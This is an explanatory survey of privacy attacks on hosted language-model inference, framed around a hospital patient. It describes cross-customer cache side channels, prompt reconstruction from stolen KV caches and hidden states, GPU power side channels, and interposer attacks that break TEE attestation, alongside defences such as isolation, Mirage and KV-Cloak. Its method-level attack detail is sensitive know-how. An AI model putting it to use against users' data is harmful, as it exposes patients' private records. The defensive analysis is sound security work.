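In 2024, Gu and colleagues found that seven commercial providers reused caches across customers. Most providers have since limited reuse to a single account or organisation, according to Fahey (2026). Fahey's audit, *CacheProbe*, tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. One account sent a long string of random letters, which nobody else could have sent by chance, and a second account then sent a string with the same first 95%. Fahey found no sign of cache sharing between the accounts when they contacted the providers directly.

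The result changed when both accounts went through the gateway OpenRouter. By default, OpenRouter uses its own accounts with the providers, so all its customers look like one organisation to a provider. Groq reported reuse across customers in every test. Fireworks answered the second customer measurably faster. OpenAI reported reuse in 4.8% of requests, but the rate should have been zero because the text was random. The separation returned when OpenRouter used each customer's own provider account. Fahey tested only one model per provider, so the audit cannot show how common the problem is.

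In a wider study in August 2026, Sun and colleagues tested the 28 most-used closed models on OpenRouter that met their criteria. They found cache reuse across customers for 12, which handled about a third of the traffic to the 28. The tests were inconclusive for 11 others. The researchers also installed five open-source gateways, which a hospital might run to give its departments a single point of access to models. None of the five gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers shared an account, all five exposed one customer's cache to the other, with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

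Someone with this access can easily confirm a guessed text, but recovering an unknown one takes much more work. Through one commercial service, Sun and colleagues recovered eight unknown words in a row, choosing between four options for each, in 258 requests including checks. They calculate that the same method would need 98,370 requests with 2,048 options per word. Two attempts with eight options per word stopped early because a reply lacked the expected cache reading. All of these experiments, like Fahey's, used the researchers' own accounts and prompts, so they demonstrate a weakness but don't show that anyone has exploited it against patients.

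Even without a gateway, the limits on reuse follow the provider's accounts, which may not match how a hospital is organised.

| Service | Requests that can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | All those from one organisation |
| Anthropic's own service | All those from one workspace, a subdivision of an organisation |
| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | All those from one organisation |
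| OpenAI's models on Azure | All those from one subscription |
| A gateway that uses its own provider account | Potentially those of all its clients |

Suppose Ms Marsh's hospital is one organisation at OpenAI, and the wards and the research department have separately billed access keys. Sun and colleagues point out that two keys in the same OpenAI organisation share one cache. A data scientist in the research department who knows the template could send it with Ms Marsh's age, sex and a suspected diagnosis, then check how many cached tokens the reply reports. Heavy traffic doesn't distort that number. The service's 1,024-token minimum makes guessing harder, though a long template makes it easier to reach. The service also appears to count in steps of 128, so the data scientist would have to get a whole step right to see any change.

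Isolation by organisation protects Ms Marsh from strangers, but not from people inside the organisation, who are the most likely to know her and care about her diagnosis. A guess they send to the model also looks like any other research request, unlike opening her chart.

### Keeping users apart

Separate accounts are the clearest remedy. A hospital can give each department its own workspace at Anthropic or its own subscription on Azure. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI does not let customers create additional organisations themselves, so a hospital would have to arrange this with the company. Separating clients is harder for gateways that serve thousands of them, because Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation.

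A cache key, the label that OpenAI advises companies to set for each of their customers, is a weaker substitute. Fahey describes it as a hint about which server should handle a request, so two customers with different keys can still reach the same server. In a test by Sun and colleagues, reuse between customers stopped when the gateway calculated the key from the customer's login, but returned when customers could choose the key, because the attacker copied the victim's. OpenAI does not promise that the key separates customers, so a hospital should not rely on it to do so.

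#### Keys bound to the user

A hospital that runs its own server can tie cache entries to individual users. The server calculates a secret number from each user's login and adds it to the code of the first block. Each later code depends on the one before, so the whole chain is specific to that user and a colleague's guess never matches. vLLM already has a setting for this. Addagada's version took about 1.3 microseconds per request, and no simulated attack succeeded against it, but that result follows from the design and is little evidence of how it would perform in a hospital.

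The main drawback of full isolation is that users can't reuse each other's cached computation, and estimates of the resulting delay differ. In tests by Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025, *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*), full isolation delayed the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. Yan and Zhang measured 44% to 46% on their 14-billion-parameter model. The delay grows as users have more text in common.

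A version with less overhead starts the separation where the shared template ends. Addagada estimates that it would keep about 93% of the saving for a 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, but has not measured this. Sun and colleagues modelled a similar split, with long public instructions followed by private text, and put the overhead at 1.7% to 2.5%. The private part must begin exactly where the server starts a new block, or the block on the boundary will mix public and private tokens.

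Discharge letters need little of this refinement. Most of Ms Marsh's prompt is her own notes, which only the staff treating her have a legitimate reason to send. Full isolation loses only the reuse of the template between doctors, and Dr Okafor will not notice the extra fraction of a second in a letter that takes much longer to write. If he clicks the button twice, the server can still reuse his own earlier request. A hospital that cannot change its server can get much the same effect by putting a random number at the start of each prompt, because the server stops reusing earlier work at the first difference between prompts. However, a second click then no longer reuses the first request.

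#### Sharing only harmless text

Selective sharing is meant to keep more of the speed by reusing only text that contains nothing private. Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, first marks every new cache entry as private. It then checks the text in the background with fixed patterns, a small language model and, for uncertain cases, the main model. Only entries that pass are shared. On average, more than 94% of attempts to tell cached from uncached sensitive text failed. SafeKV delivered the first token up to 40.58% sooner than full isolation.

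The checks are less reliable on longer prompts, where the context determines what is sensitive, which is where hospitals need them most. The fixed patterns, which look for things like telephone numbers, were 37% to 39% accurate on their own. The small model was about 97% accurate on simple prompts but only about 50% on longer ones. The strongest main model raised accuracy on the longer prompts to over 90%. A sentence such as "started treatment after the positive result" contains no name or number, but in Ms Marsh's notes it could reveal that she has HIV.

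*CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps individual sensitive tokens out of the shared cache and shares everything around them. In the paper's tests, an attacker with unlimited guesses recovered none of the marked tokens from the cache, but correctly inferred 2.2% of them from the surrounding words. The first token arrived up to 4.5 times sooner than without sharing. Any sensitive token the detector misses is still shared, and the tests used scientific papers, stories and meeting transcripts, in which private details are rare. Wu, Li and colleagues note that questions about symptoms count as private in a clinical setting. By that standard, most of a discharge prompt would be private, and a careful detector would leave little to share besides the template.

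#### Delaying the answer

Yan and Zhang's defence, Mirage, leaves the shared cache in place but hides the time it saves. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after the same sensitive opening. The first causes no delay, but if the user quickly tries a second, Mirage delays that user's answers until they take about as long as answers to uncached text. In one test, a normal first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418. Because Mirage counts each user separately, ordinary requests from two doctors using the same patient's record do not add up to a false alarm. The delay happens after the model has finished computing, so the graphics processor remains free for other requests. In the tests, Mirage cut the success rates of three attacks to 0.4% or less.

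The free attempt is a weakness for Ms Marsh because a colleague who already suspects HIV needs only one guess. Yan and Zhang argue that one guess is not enough to find a secret with many possible values, which is true of an unknown name or a long passage. Mirage has a stricter setting that delays every request after a sensitive opening, including the first. In the test this took 417 milliseconds, a short wait for a discharge letter. Even with this setting, Mirage does not hide the count of cached tokens, so the colleague could still confirm the guess if the service prints that count in its replies.

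## The operator who can read hidden states and caches

A customer who probes a shared cache learns only whether a guess matches something in it, but the people who run the server can copy the cache itself. For Ms Marsh, the copy would be about ten gigabytes of keys and values. It would contain no readable text, but an operator with the right program could recover her notes from it.

Most operators would not need to, because an ordinary service holds the prompt as readable text. Reconstructing text from numbers is worth the trouble only for someone who has the numbers without the text, which can happen in several ways:

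- Storage: some services keep caches for up to 24 hours, and the staff who manage the storage may have no access to prompts.
- Transfer: some services process the prompt on one machine and write the answer on another, so the cache crosses the provider's internal network.
- Protected hardware: a server may process the prompt inside a TEE but keep the cache outside it to run faster.
- Split inference: the hospital runs the first layers itself and sends only hidden states to the cloud.

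### How a guess confirms a token

Because each entry in the KV cache depends only on its own token and the ones before it, anyone with the cache and a copy of the model can rebuild the text from the beginning. Suppose an attacker has already recovered the words "HIV test". The attacker runs the model on "HIV test negative", "HIV test pending" and "HIV test positive", and compares the key of the last token with the stolen key at that position. The wrong words give clearly different numbers and the right one matches almost exactly. In symbols, the attacker picks the token

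t* = the t that minimises distance( K_stolen(i), K_own(i; x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, t) )

where K_stolen(i) is the stolen key at position i, and K_own is the key that the attacker's copy of the model computes for token t after the text recovered so far, x₁ to xᵢ₋₁.

Llama-3, a widely used open model, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Recovering a 10,000-token prompt one token at a time would take at most 1.28 billion guesses, and usually far fewer, because the model can rank the most likely next tokens. An operator may also already know the prompt's template.

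The method would fail if two different prompts produced the same hidden states. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that this almost never happens. For any two prompts, the difference between their hidden states is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of weights. They ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights fall outside the thin set with probability one, and training does not move them into it. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state.

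The SIPIT algorithm recovers the exact text by guessing and checking, but it needs the hidden states of every token at one layer. The last token's state alone identifies the prompt in principle, though the SIPIT paper leaves an efficient way of reading it to future work. The proof that hidden states identify the prompt has exceptions, including models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory, which is common in practice.

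*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) agrees that transformers, the type of model in question, are invertible when their inputs are restricted to real language. They are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, most of which correspond to no text, because several of their operations can turn different inputs into the same output. Ms Marsh's notes are real language, so this exception does not protect her.

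Some newer models also keep a recurrent state, in which many tokens contribute to the same numbers, so an entry may not correspond to any one word.

### Three attacks on a stolen cache

*Shadow in the Cache* uses 1,000 real chatbot conversations to test what a provider could recover from a cache if it had the model's weights but could not look inside the graphics processor during the computation.

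A layer computes each key and value by multiplying the token's numbers by a fixed matrix. In the inversion attack, an attacker who knows the matrix undoes the multiplication. This reveals words only in the first layer, before the model has mixed in the context, and generally only in older models. Newer models mostly use matrices that output fewer numbers than they take in, so many inputs give the same output.

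The collision attack works by guessing and checking, and it can use any single layer. If the model has 32 layers, an operator would have to copy only one layer of Ms Marsh's cache, about 300 megabytes.

In the injection attack, the operator loads the stolen cache into a copy of the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The model then continues as if it had just read the conversation. The attack requires every layer of the cache but no guessing.

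The table shows how similar in meaning the recovered text was to the original. A score of 1 means identical, and unrelated text would score below about 0.1.

| Attack | Older model (LLaMA-7B) | Newer model (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | Fine-tuned model, attacker has only the original | Attacker has the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, first layer | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Collision, first layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
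| Collision, middle layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Collision, last layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Injection, all layers | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

The collision scores assume that the attacker has first run known text through the model to learn how close a true match should be. Without this step, the program accepts matches by a rule of thumb, and the scores on LLaMA-3.1-8B were between 0.65 and 0.87. Each wrong token it tests has about a 0.13% chance of passing. If the right token is typically the eighth candidate, the program accepts a wrong one about once every 110 tokens, and every later comparison starts from the wrong text. An operator can easily avoid this problem, because anyone who runs the model can feed it known text.

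The attack is also fast. On a model with one billion parameters, recovering a conversation from one layer took 2.17 seconds on average when the program tried only the most likely eighth of the vocabulary. The results come from ordinary conversations, not clinical notes, and from models of up to eight billion parameters. Two other test sets, of general instructions and mathematics problems, gave similar results, so the subject of the text probably matters little.

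Keeping the model secret does help, as the last column shows, but the operator of the server normally has the model.

### Working backwards from hidden states

Researchers first recovered text from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole passage. Hospital search tools may store an embedding of every note so that a search for "immune deficiency" also finds notes that mention HIV. Morris and colleagues reconstructed source text from such embeddings in 2023, as Fu and colleagues point out. A company that stores only embeddings of Ms Marsh's notes therefore still holds sensitive data about her.

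The dozens of layers between the words and the hidden states inside a large language model give the words little protection, as Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Their adversary either runs some of the model's layers or is an outside auditor who monitors hidden states for signs of false or unsafe answers.

The attack starts from blank input embeddings and adjusts them step by step until the model produces the stolen hidden states. It then looks up the tokens whose embeddings are closest to the result. In deep layers the adjustments become unstable, so the attack builds the input from about 4,000 basic patterns instead of choosing among more than 120,000 tokens.

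Dong and colleagues tested this attack on the 25 longest prompts from each of two public collections of medical questions, using hidden states from the middle layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. With the best settings, the F1 scores for recovered tokens were 97.9 out of 100 for mental health questions and 96.7 for descriptions of symptoms. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the attack scored 88.3 on the mental health questions, but it took seven times as long and used ten times as much memory.

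The program's mistakes were often near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" where the patient had written "friend". "Positive" and "negative" may also have similar input embeddings, so a single recovered word about a test result is weaker evidence than the overall score suggests. An attacker can check which word is right by running both versions through the model and comparing their hidden states with the captured ones.

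When the attacker does not know the model, Dong and colleagues train a second model to translate hidden states into text. They trained it on 9,485 general-purpose prompts, and it scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. It sometimes left out whole sentences, and it did badly on programming questions, which were quite different from its training data. Clinical notes may cause similar problems because of their abbreviations and clipped sentences, but an attacker could train on public medical text instead.

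### When the hospital runs the first layers itself

Split inference appeals to hospitals that want a large model but cannot afford the hardware for all of it. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, tested a similar arrangement, in which several participants each run some of the layers. One participant is honest-but-curious and records the hidden states it receives. The attack first estimates the numbers that represent the input tokens, as in the study by Dong and colleagues, but keeps them close to those of real tokens. It then tests about 20 candidates for each position in order, ten that fit the estimated numbers and ten that a smaller language model rates as likely. At each position, it chooses the candidate whose hidden state best matches the recorded one.

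With four participants, the last one received hidden states that had passed through 60 layers of Llama-65B and used them to recover 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews. The best earlier method recovered 22.8%. With five participants, accuracy depended on the participant's position.

| Layers already run | Tokens recovered | Names and key terms recovered whole |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
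| 32 | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| 48 | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 87.5% | 65.5% |

Running more layers in the hospital adds little privacy. If the hospital ran 64 layers, it would do 80% of the work, and the cloud could still recover seven out of eight tokens. Recovery was also above 90% on a set of medical records about services and procedures. In the two examples that Qu and colleagues print, the errors cluster near the beginning. The beginning of a discharge prompt is the template, which the operator may already know.

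Fine-tuning its own layers and keeping the changes secret may help a hospital slow an attacker down, but the hospital can't count on this for protection. Qu and colleagues tested it with LoRA, a common method that adds a small set of new weights to a public model. Their attacker knew the public model and estimated the secret weights along with the text. Recovery was still 85.4% on a general chatbot and 90.5% on a medical model. Dong and colleagues had less success with a different medical model, where their attack scored only 43.4 even after they trained a copy to imitate it.

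The translation attack does not need the model's weights, but it needs pairs of known texts and their hidden states. A cloud operator can collect these pairs only by getting their own text through the hospital's layers, so the hospital should not let outsiders use those layers, for example through a public chatbot on the same server.

The model's answer is a bigger problem, because in the arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, the last participant also turns the final hidden state into words. If the cloud runs every layer after the hospital's, it writes the discharge letter and has Ms Marsh's diagnosis in plain text, without having to invert any hidden states. To prevent this, the hospital would have to run the last layers as well. Each new token would then require a round trip to the cloud, which would still receive hidden states for every word of the letter.

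### Adding noise

The usual way to blur numbers is to add random noise to them, and differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs A and B and any possible output,

P(output from A) ≤ e^ε × P(output from B)

With ε = 1, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one input as under the other, so an observer learns little about which input was used. A larger ε gives a weaker guarantee.

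*Shadow in the Cache* applies such noise to the KV cache. At ε = 1 or 10, a small Llama model did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test. The model became usable only when ε was raised to 100 million, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Noise this weak still cut the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on the same test from 66.8% to 28.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The other studies found a similar pattern.

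| What the defender changed | Effect on the model | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the KV cache, ε = 100 million | Knowledge test falls from 66.8% to 28.3% | Similarity of the recovered text still 0.64 to 1.00 |
| Strong noise in the hidden states between participants | Much less fluent text | Token recovery falls from 88.4% to 79.5% |
| Light noise in the model's input numbers | Knowledge test below 40% | Almost none |
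| Heavy noise in the model's input numbers | Knowledge test at guessing level | Attack fails |
| Deleting 70% of the hidden state at random | Knowledge test near guessing level | Recovered text still over 70% similar |

The second row comes from Qu and colleagues, and the last three from Dong and colleagues. Rounding did not help much either. Dong and colleagues found that rounding the model's weights to four bits barely affected their attack. Qu and colleagues rounded the transmitted hidden states to four bits, which hindered recovery but also ruined the text.

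These results look worse than those Du and colleagues reported for their noise defence, DP-Forward, but they tested it on BERT, a much smaller model that developers can train to cope with noise. Dong and colleagues think the approach only suits small models because larger ones lose too much performance.

A trained defence might do better than random noise. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) train the hospital's side of a split model to send as little information about the prompt as the task allows. They report that this reduces attack success by up to 35% compared with existing defences. After a 35% reduction, an attack that recovers 88% of tokens would still recover more than half of them.

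Better training also cannot make a defence of this kind hide information that the cloud needs to write the letter. The letter has to mention Ms Marsh's HIV, so if the cloud does most of the writing, the numbers it receives must contain her diagnosis in some form. Noise or training could hide details the letter does not need, such as her job, but software that removes them from the notes beforehand is simpler and more reliable.

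### Shuffling and masking the numbers

Shuffling the numbers in a hidden state destroys no information, and the model loses no accuracy if its weights are reordered to match. *CENTAUR* (2024), a system for private inference, relies partly on this shuffling. A hidden state of 768 numbers has 768! possible orders, far too many to try. In CENTAUR's tests, an inversion program could reconstruct the text only if at least 75% of the numbers were in their original places.

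But an attacker who can check one token at a time does not need to search the 768! possible orders, because sorting removes the effect of the shuffle. Any shuffle of (0.2, −1.1, 0.7), for example, sorts to (−1.1, 0.2, 0.7). The attacker can compute the hidden state for each guessed token, sort it, and compare it with the sorted stolen state. Thomas and colleagues used this method in their vocabulary-matching attack, which *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) describes as cancelling one shuffle by sorting and then finding the other by looking for the nearest match.

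The report's own system, AloePri, uses a secret list to replace the tokens with others. It transforms the model's weights and adds noise to them, so that the server's hidden states no longer match those of the public model. *OSNIP* (2026) instead disguises the numbers before they leave the user, and assumes a server that follows the rules but logs everything it receives. A third party that both sides trust builds the disguising program, so a hospital that adopted it would have another organisation to check.

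KV-Shield, the phone defence by Yang and colleagues, shuffles the KV cache. *Shadow in the Cache* argues that this has two weaknesses, but doesn't test them. The shuffle always uses the same order, so an operator can work that order out by feeding in known text. The shuffle also disrupts the way most current models keep track of word order.

The alternative in the same paper, KV-Cloak, stores a disguised version of each block of the cache:

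K′ = S · P · (K + A) · M

K is the original block, and S and M are secret matrices that mix its rows and columns. P shuffles the tokens within the block in a new order each time. A adds large secret numbers in known places so that the server can work out the shuffle later without storing it. In the tests, every attack on the disguised cache produced text no closer to the original than random text, and the models were as accurate as before.

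KV-Cloak is also fast, adding 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache in a simple test program, compared with about three seconds for AES, a standard encryption method. For Ms Marsh's ten gigabytes, KV-Cloak would add 0.15 seconds and AES about 30 seconds. The test program was not optimised, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

The KV-Cloak paper shows that an operator who can run chosen text could solve for S and M with little computation if nothing else changed, so the protection depends mainly on the shuffle. Blocks of 16 tokens, which vLLM uses, can be shuffled into 16! or about 21 trillion orders. By the paper's formula, breaking the disguise would take roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The paper calls this infeasible, but if the formula is roughly right, a cloud provider with a thousand modern graphics processors could do it in minutes. Blocks of 32 tokens raise the number of operations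 to about 10⁴¹, which is out of reach, and they were slightly faster in the paper's tests. A hospital considering KV-Cloak should ask for 32-token blocks.

KV-Cloak also assumes that the operator cannot read its secret matrices, since an operator who has them can undo the disguise. The researchers would keep the matrices in a TEE.

### Computing on data the server cannot read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read. The hospital encrypts the numbers, the server calculates with the encrypted values, and only the hospital can decrypt the result. The server could produce Ms Marsh's letter without being able to read her notes or the letter. Qu et al. and Dong et al. both consider this too slow for large language models, though neither group timed it.

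Secure multi-party computation divides the work between parties that each hold a part of the data that is meaningless on its own. Ms Marsh's age, 61, could become 417 on one computer and −356 on another. Her age can't be worked out from either number alone, but the two add up to 61. The computers can add such numbers without communicating. They have to exchange messages to multiply them or to apply the exponential function in the attention formula, and a language model performs these operations a great many times for each token.

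PermLLM, by Zheng and colleagues, saves time by combining shuffling with numbers split into two parts. At the three seconds per token measured in 2024, a 600-token letter would still take half an hour, which might be acceptable if Dr Okafor asked for it the evening before. However, the tests used prompts of at most 62 tokens, and Ms Marsh's prompt could be 10,000 tokens long.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the shuffling has no strict proof of security, and that someone with enormous computing power could try every possible input until one matched the shuffled numbers. With vocabulary matching, this search takes far less computation wherever the attacker can test each token separately. PermLLM avoids the danger by showing the shuffled numbers only to the user, who already knows the prompt. For a hospital, the user is the hospital itself, so the cloud never receives those numbers.

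Dong and colleagues recommend that hospitals needing an answer within seconds run the whole model on processors that shield their memory from the operator, rather than protect only the hidden states passed between its layers.

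## Power readings, shared chips and sealed hardware

Shielded memory hides the numbers a model stores, but the processor's power draw still varies with the data it is processing. In November 2026, Fu and colleagues used power readings to infer facts about people whose text the observer had never seen.

### Facts that survive in a compressed history

The study covers a newer kind of model in which some layers keep a recurrent state instead of separate keys and values for each token. This state is a block of numbers that stays the same size however long the text becomes. Each token changes it a little, and the model's learned weights determine how quickly older content fades. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super combine such layers with ordinary attention layers, which still have a KV cache.

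A recurrent state suits long records because it does not grow, but nobody can remove a single fact from it. Ms Marsh's HIV diagnosis would affect the same numbers as thousands of other words in her notes. If the service stores the state and reuses it for a later request, deleting "HIV" from the visible conversation does not remove the diagnosis's effect on the state.

Fu and colleagues tested three levels of access:

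- Part of the state: the observer copies 8,192 of its 4.7 million numbers, for instance while the server moves the state to other storage.
- Power traces from a device in hand: the observer measures the electricity a chip draws while it reads the state.
- Whole-GPU power: the observer has an ordinary account on a computer whose graphics processor (GPU) serves several users, and reads the total power that the GPU reports.

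At every level, the observer knows which model is running and has practised on other people's histories with known answers.

| Access | What the observer wanted | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the state, each number reduced to a value from 0 to 8 | A private fact with four possible values | Right for 84% and 89% of people in two runs | 25% |
| Part of the state, at full precision | The age of the text's author | Wrong by 6.6 years on average | 11.3 years |
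| Power traces from a device in hand | A private fact with four possible values | Right for 49 of 64 people | 18 of 64 |
| Whole-GPU power, with only the recurrent state private | The age of the text's author | Wrong by 7.8 years on average | 11.3 years |
| Whole-GPU power, with the whole session private | The age of the text's author | Wrong by 9.6 years on average | 11.3 years |

The baseline for age is the error from always guessing the median age of the practice group. For the power traces, the baseline is the result when the chip processed public numbers instead of the person's own.

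After 24 further exchanges about public matters, the observer could still detect the private fact, though much less reliably. It was right 42% of the time, compared with 21% for otherwise identical conversations in which the researchers had replaced the fact. The age results are closer to a medical inference because the researchers kept the age labels out of the model's input, so the observer had to infer age from traces that the author's writing had left in the state.

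The researchers recorded the power traces from a small programmable chip running at 10 megahertz, on which they had built one step of the model's calculation. The chip performed the same operations in the same order for everyone, so only the data could change the readings. Fu and colleagues write that one complete read of the state is enough to reveal the secret. But each recording in their test averaged 25 reads, with every part of a read repeated 64 times, and they had first made recordings for 512 other people. A data-centre GPU performs thousands of operations at once, which would probably hide this signal.

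### Reading a neighbour's power use

Cloud companies can split one NVIDIA GPU into partitions, each with its own memory and computing units, and rent them to different customers. The partitions keep customers out of each other's memory, but the power sensor measures the whole chip. On the researchers' machine, a program without administrator rights could read the chip's total power use from inside a small partition. In the experiments, however, the observer ran on the host computer, outside the partitions.

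The leak comes from the mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. The choice of experts depends partly on the recurrent state. The researchers processed a victim's session together with 15 copies of a public reference session. Each expert that only the victim's session needed added work, which delayed the end of the batch and the resulting drop in the GPU's power use. The average delay in a validation test was about 1.1 seconds. The observer timed the drop against four different reference sessions to get four measures of how far the victim's state was from known ones, and a program converted these into an age.

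The attack needed favourable conditions. Someone had to send the same public text to the victim's session many times, with calibration runs on the same machine. The run with only the recurrent state private took 320 seconds per person, on a GPU where the researchers had removed the unused partition and kept other jobs out of the victim's partition. In the run with the whole session private, one ordinary account did everything, but the service let that account add text to the victim's session without seeing the replies. A real service that let a colleague continue Ms Marsh's session would normally show the colleague the replies too, so the colleague could ask about her condition without needing the attack.

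The study also attacked the researchers' own workloads, which were built from invented people, and each whole-GPU result rests on the same 60 authors. An age estimate that is off by nearly eight years is no threat to Ms Marsh, because a neighbour could guess her age more accurately by looking at her. The study did not try to infer a diagnosis from whole-GPU power. The result matters more as a warning about partitions, because earlier GPU side-channel studies had mostly identified the model or the workload, while this one identified something about a person.

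A hospital that runs its own server can easily stop ordinary accounts from reading the GPU's sensors. After an earlier study, NVIDIA recommended turning this telemetry off for partitioned GPUs. Another simple remedy is to protect a stored recurrent state as strictly as the prompt and clear it when the session ends.

### How sealed hardware works

These measures are for a hospital that controls the server. If a cloud company controls it, the hospital has to keep the company from seeing patient data. Google Cloud, for instance, rents out machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, both of which have a mode that shields data from the company operating them.

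The hospital's software runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that creates and manages the virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that turn a virtual machine into a trusted execution environment (TEE). Sending Ms Marsh's notes to a TEE takes five steps.

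1. The provider starts the virtual machine. The processor creates a secret memory key, which the hypervisor cannot obtain, and encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to main memory.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the software that the machine starts with. This short code is the launch measurement, and it changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to Intel or AMD. This is attestation. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
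4. The hospital's software checks the signatures and compares the measurement with that of the version the hospital approved. If they match, it releases the key that the virtual machine needs to decrypt requests.
5. Dr Okafor's request travels under that encryption. The virtual machine decrypts the notes, passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link, and encrypts the finished letter before it leaves.

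The engineer who found Ms Marsh's notes in a memory copy would now find only scrambled data.

Step 4 works only if the hospital knows what the approved software does. A measurement confirms that the software is unchanged, but unchanged software may still write every prompt to a log. Apple addresses this in Private Cloud Compute, the service that runs its larger AI models for iPhone users. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) describes public records of the software alongside the attestation, and an authorisation step that keeps the user anonymous. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Apple's announcement in *PCC* (2024). It called the design excellent on conventional security but warned that the amount of outside review would depend on how much code Apple released.

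NVIDIA's part is harder to examine. Customers can switch on the protected mode without changing their programs, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University found that it relies on proprietary components and undocumented functions. They had to work out how the system operated before they could assess its security.

### Who the design keeps out

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, describes its threat model. The adversaries include the provider's employees with full control of the hypervisor, technicians who can touch hardware that is not running, and other customers, even one who has broken out of a virtual machine and taken over the hypervisor. The network and storage systems are also untrusted, so data that leaves the virtual machine's memory needs separate encryption. This matters if the server moves a KV cache to disk.

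SEV-SNP's design assumes, however, that whoever houses the running server will not attack the hardware. In current clouds, the same company usually houses the server and runs the hypervisor. A hospital that uses SEV-SNP to avoid trusting Google's or Microsoft's software therefore still has to trust that company not to attack the hardware.

The arrangement makes more sense when we think of people instead of companies. Thousands of a provider's engineers may be able to log in to its servers remotely, while far fewer can walk up to a particular rack. Blocking remote access stops most of the employees who could otherwise have read Ms Marsh's notes out of curiosity. It gives less protection against the company's management or a government, which can give orders to both groups.

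The threat model also has software gaps. Someone who controls the hypervisor can still see how a sealed virtual machine uses the processor and which parts of memory it reads, and researchers have built tools to analyse these patterns. AMD responded to one such tool, *SNPeek*, by classing its techniques as already known. Power readings are a similar signal. NVIDIA's advice to disable telemetry also covers confidential GPUs, although Fu and colleagues did not test their method on one.

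### Attacks on the memory modules

In 2025 and 2026, researchers used cheap equipment to break the assumption about physical access at least four times. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can observe or interfere with the traffic between processor and memory.

The attacks exploit a compromise in the encryption. In simplified form, the processor calculates

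ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

where E is the encryption function and the address is the data's location in memory. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Intel's older protection for personal computers also included a value that changed with every write, but it could cover only 512 megabytes. Servers need up to a terabyte, so the makers left that value out.

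In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded encrypted traffic and matched recurring patterns to extract the key used to prove that an Intel machine is genuine. They could then sign attestation reports for any computer. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, with parts from second-hand marketplaces, whereas earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. In one demonstration, a front end for a language model passed the check for confidential GPUs while running without any protection. According to Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack extends the same team's earlier one, Wiretap, which worked only on Intel servers with older DDR4 memory.

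Leaving that value out also means that the processor cannot tell whether the data it reads back is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this. The interposer discards a write, so the processor later reads the old data and decrypts it without an error. The attack switched a sealed Intel virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory as readable text, and restored the original settings so that the victim showed no sign of tampering. Each attempt to switch on debug mode had an even chance of working. The parts cost $159, excluding labour, and installation takes minutes.

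They also forged the launch measurement of their own virtual machine to match that of trusted software. For Ms Marsh this is the more dangerous result. To read a hospital's sealed machine, an attacker has to tamper with the server it runs on. With a forged measurement, the attacker can instead prepare their own server, redirect the hospital's connection to it, and wait for the hospital's software to approve the report and release the key. Intel's optional stronger mode for TDX would have blocked the switch to debug mode but not the forged measurement, according to The Hacker News in *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

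| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of equipment | Access required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | About $50 | Installing an interposer, older DDR4 memory only | Secrets extracted from Intel and AMD TEEs |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Installing an interposer and controlling the operating system | Intel attestation key extracted, and signing keys read from an AMD virtual machine |
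| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | One brief visit and control of the host's software | Memory of an Intel virtual machine read, attestation forged |

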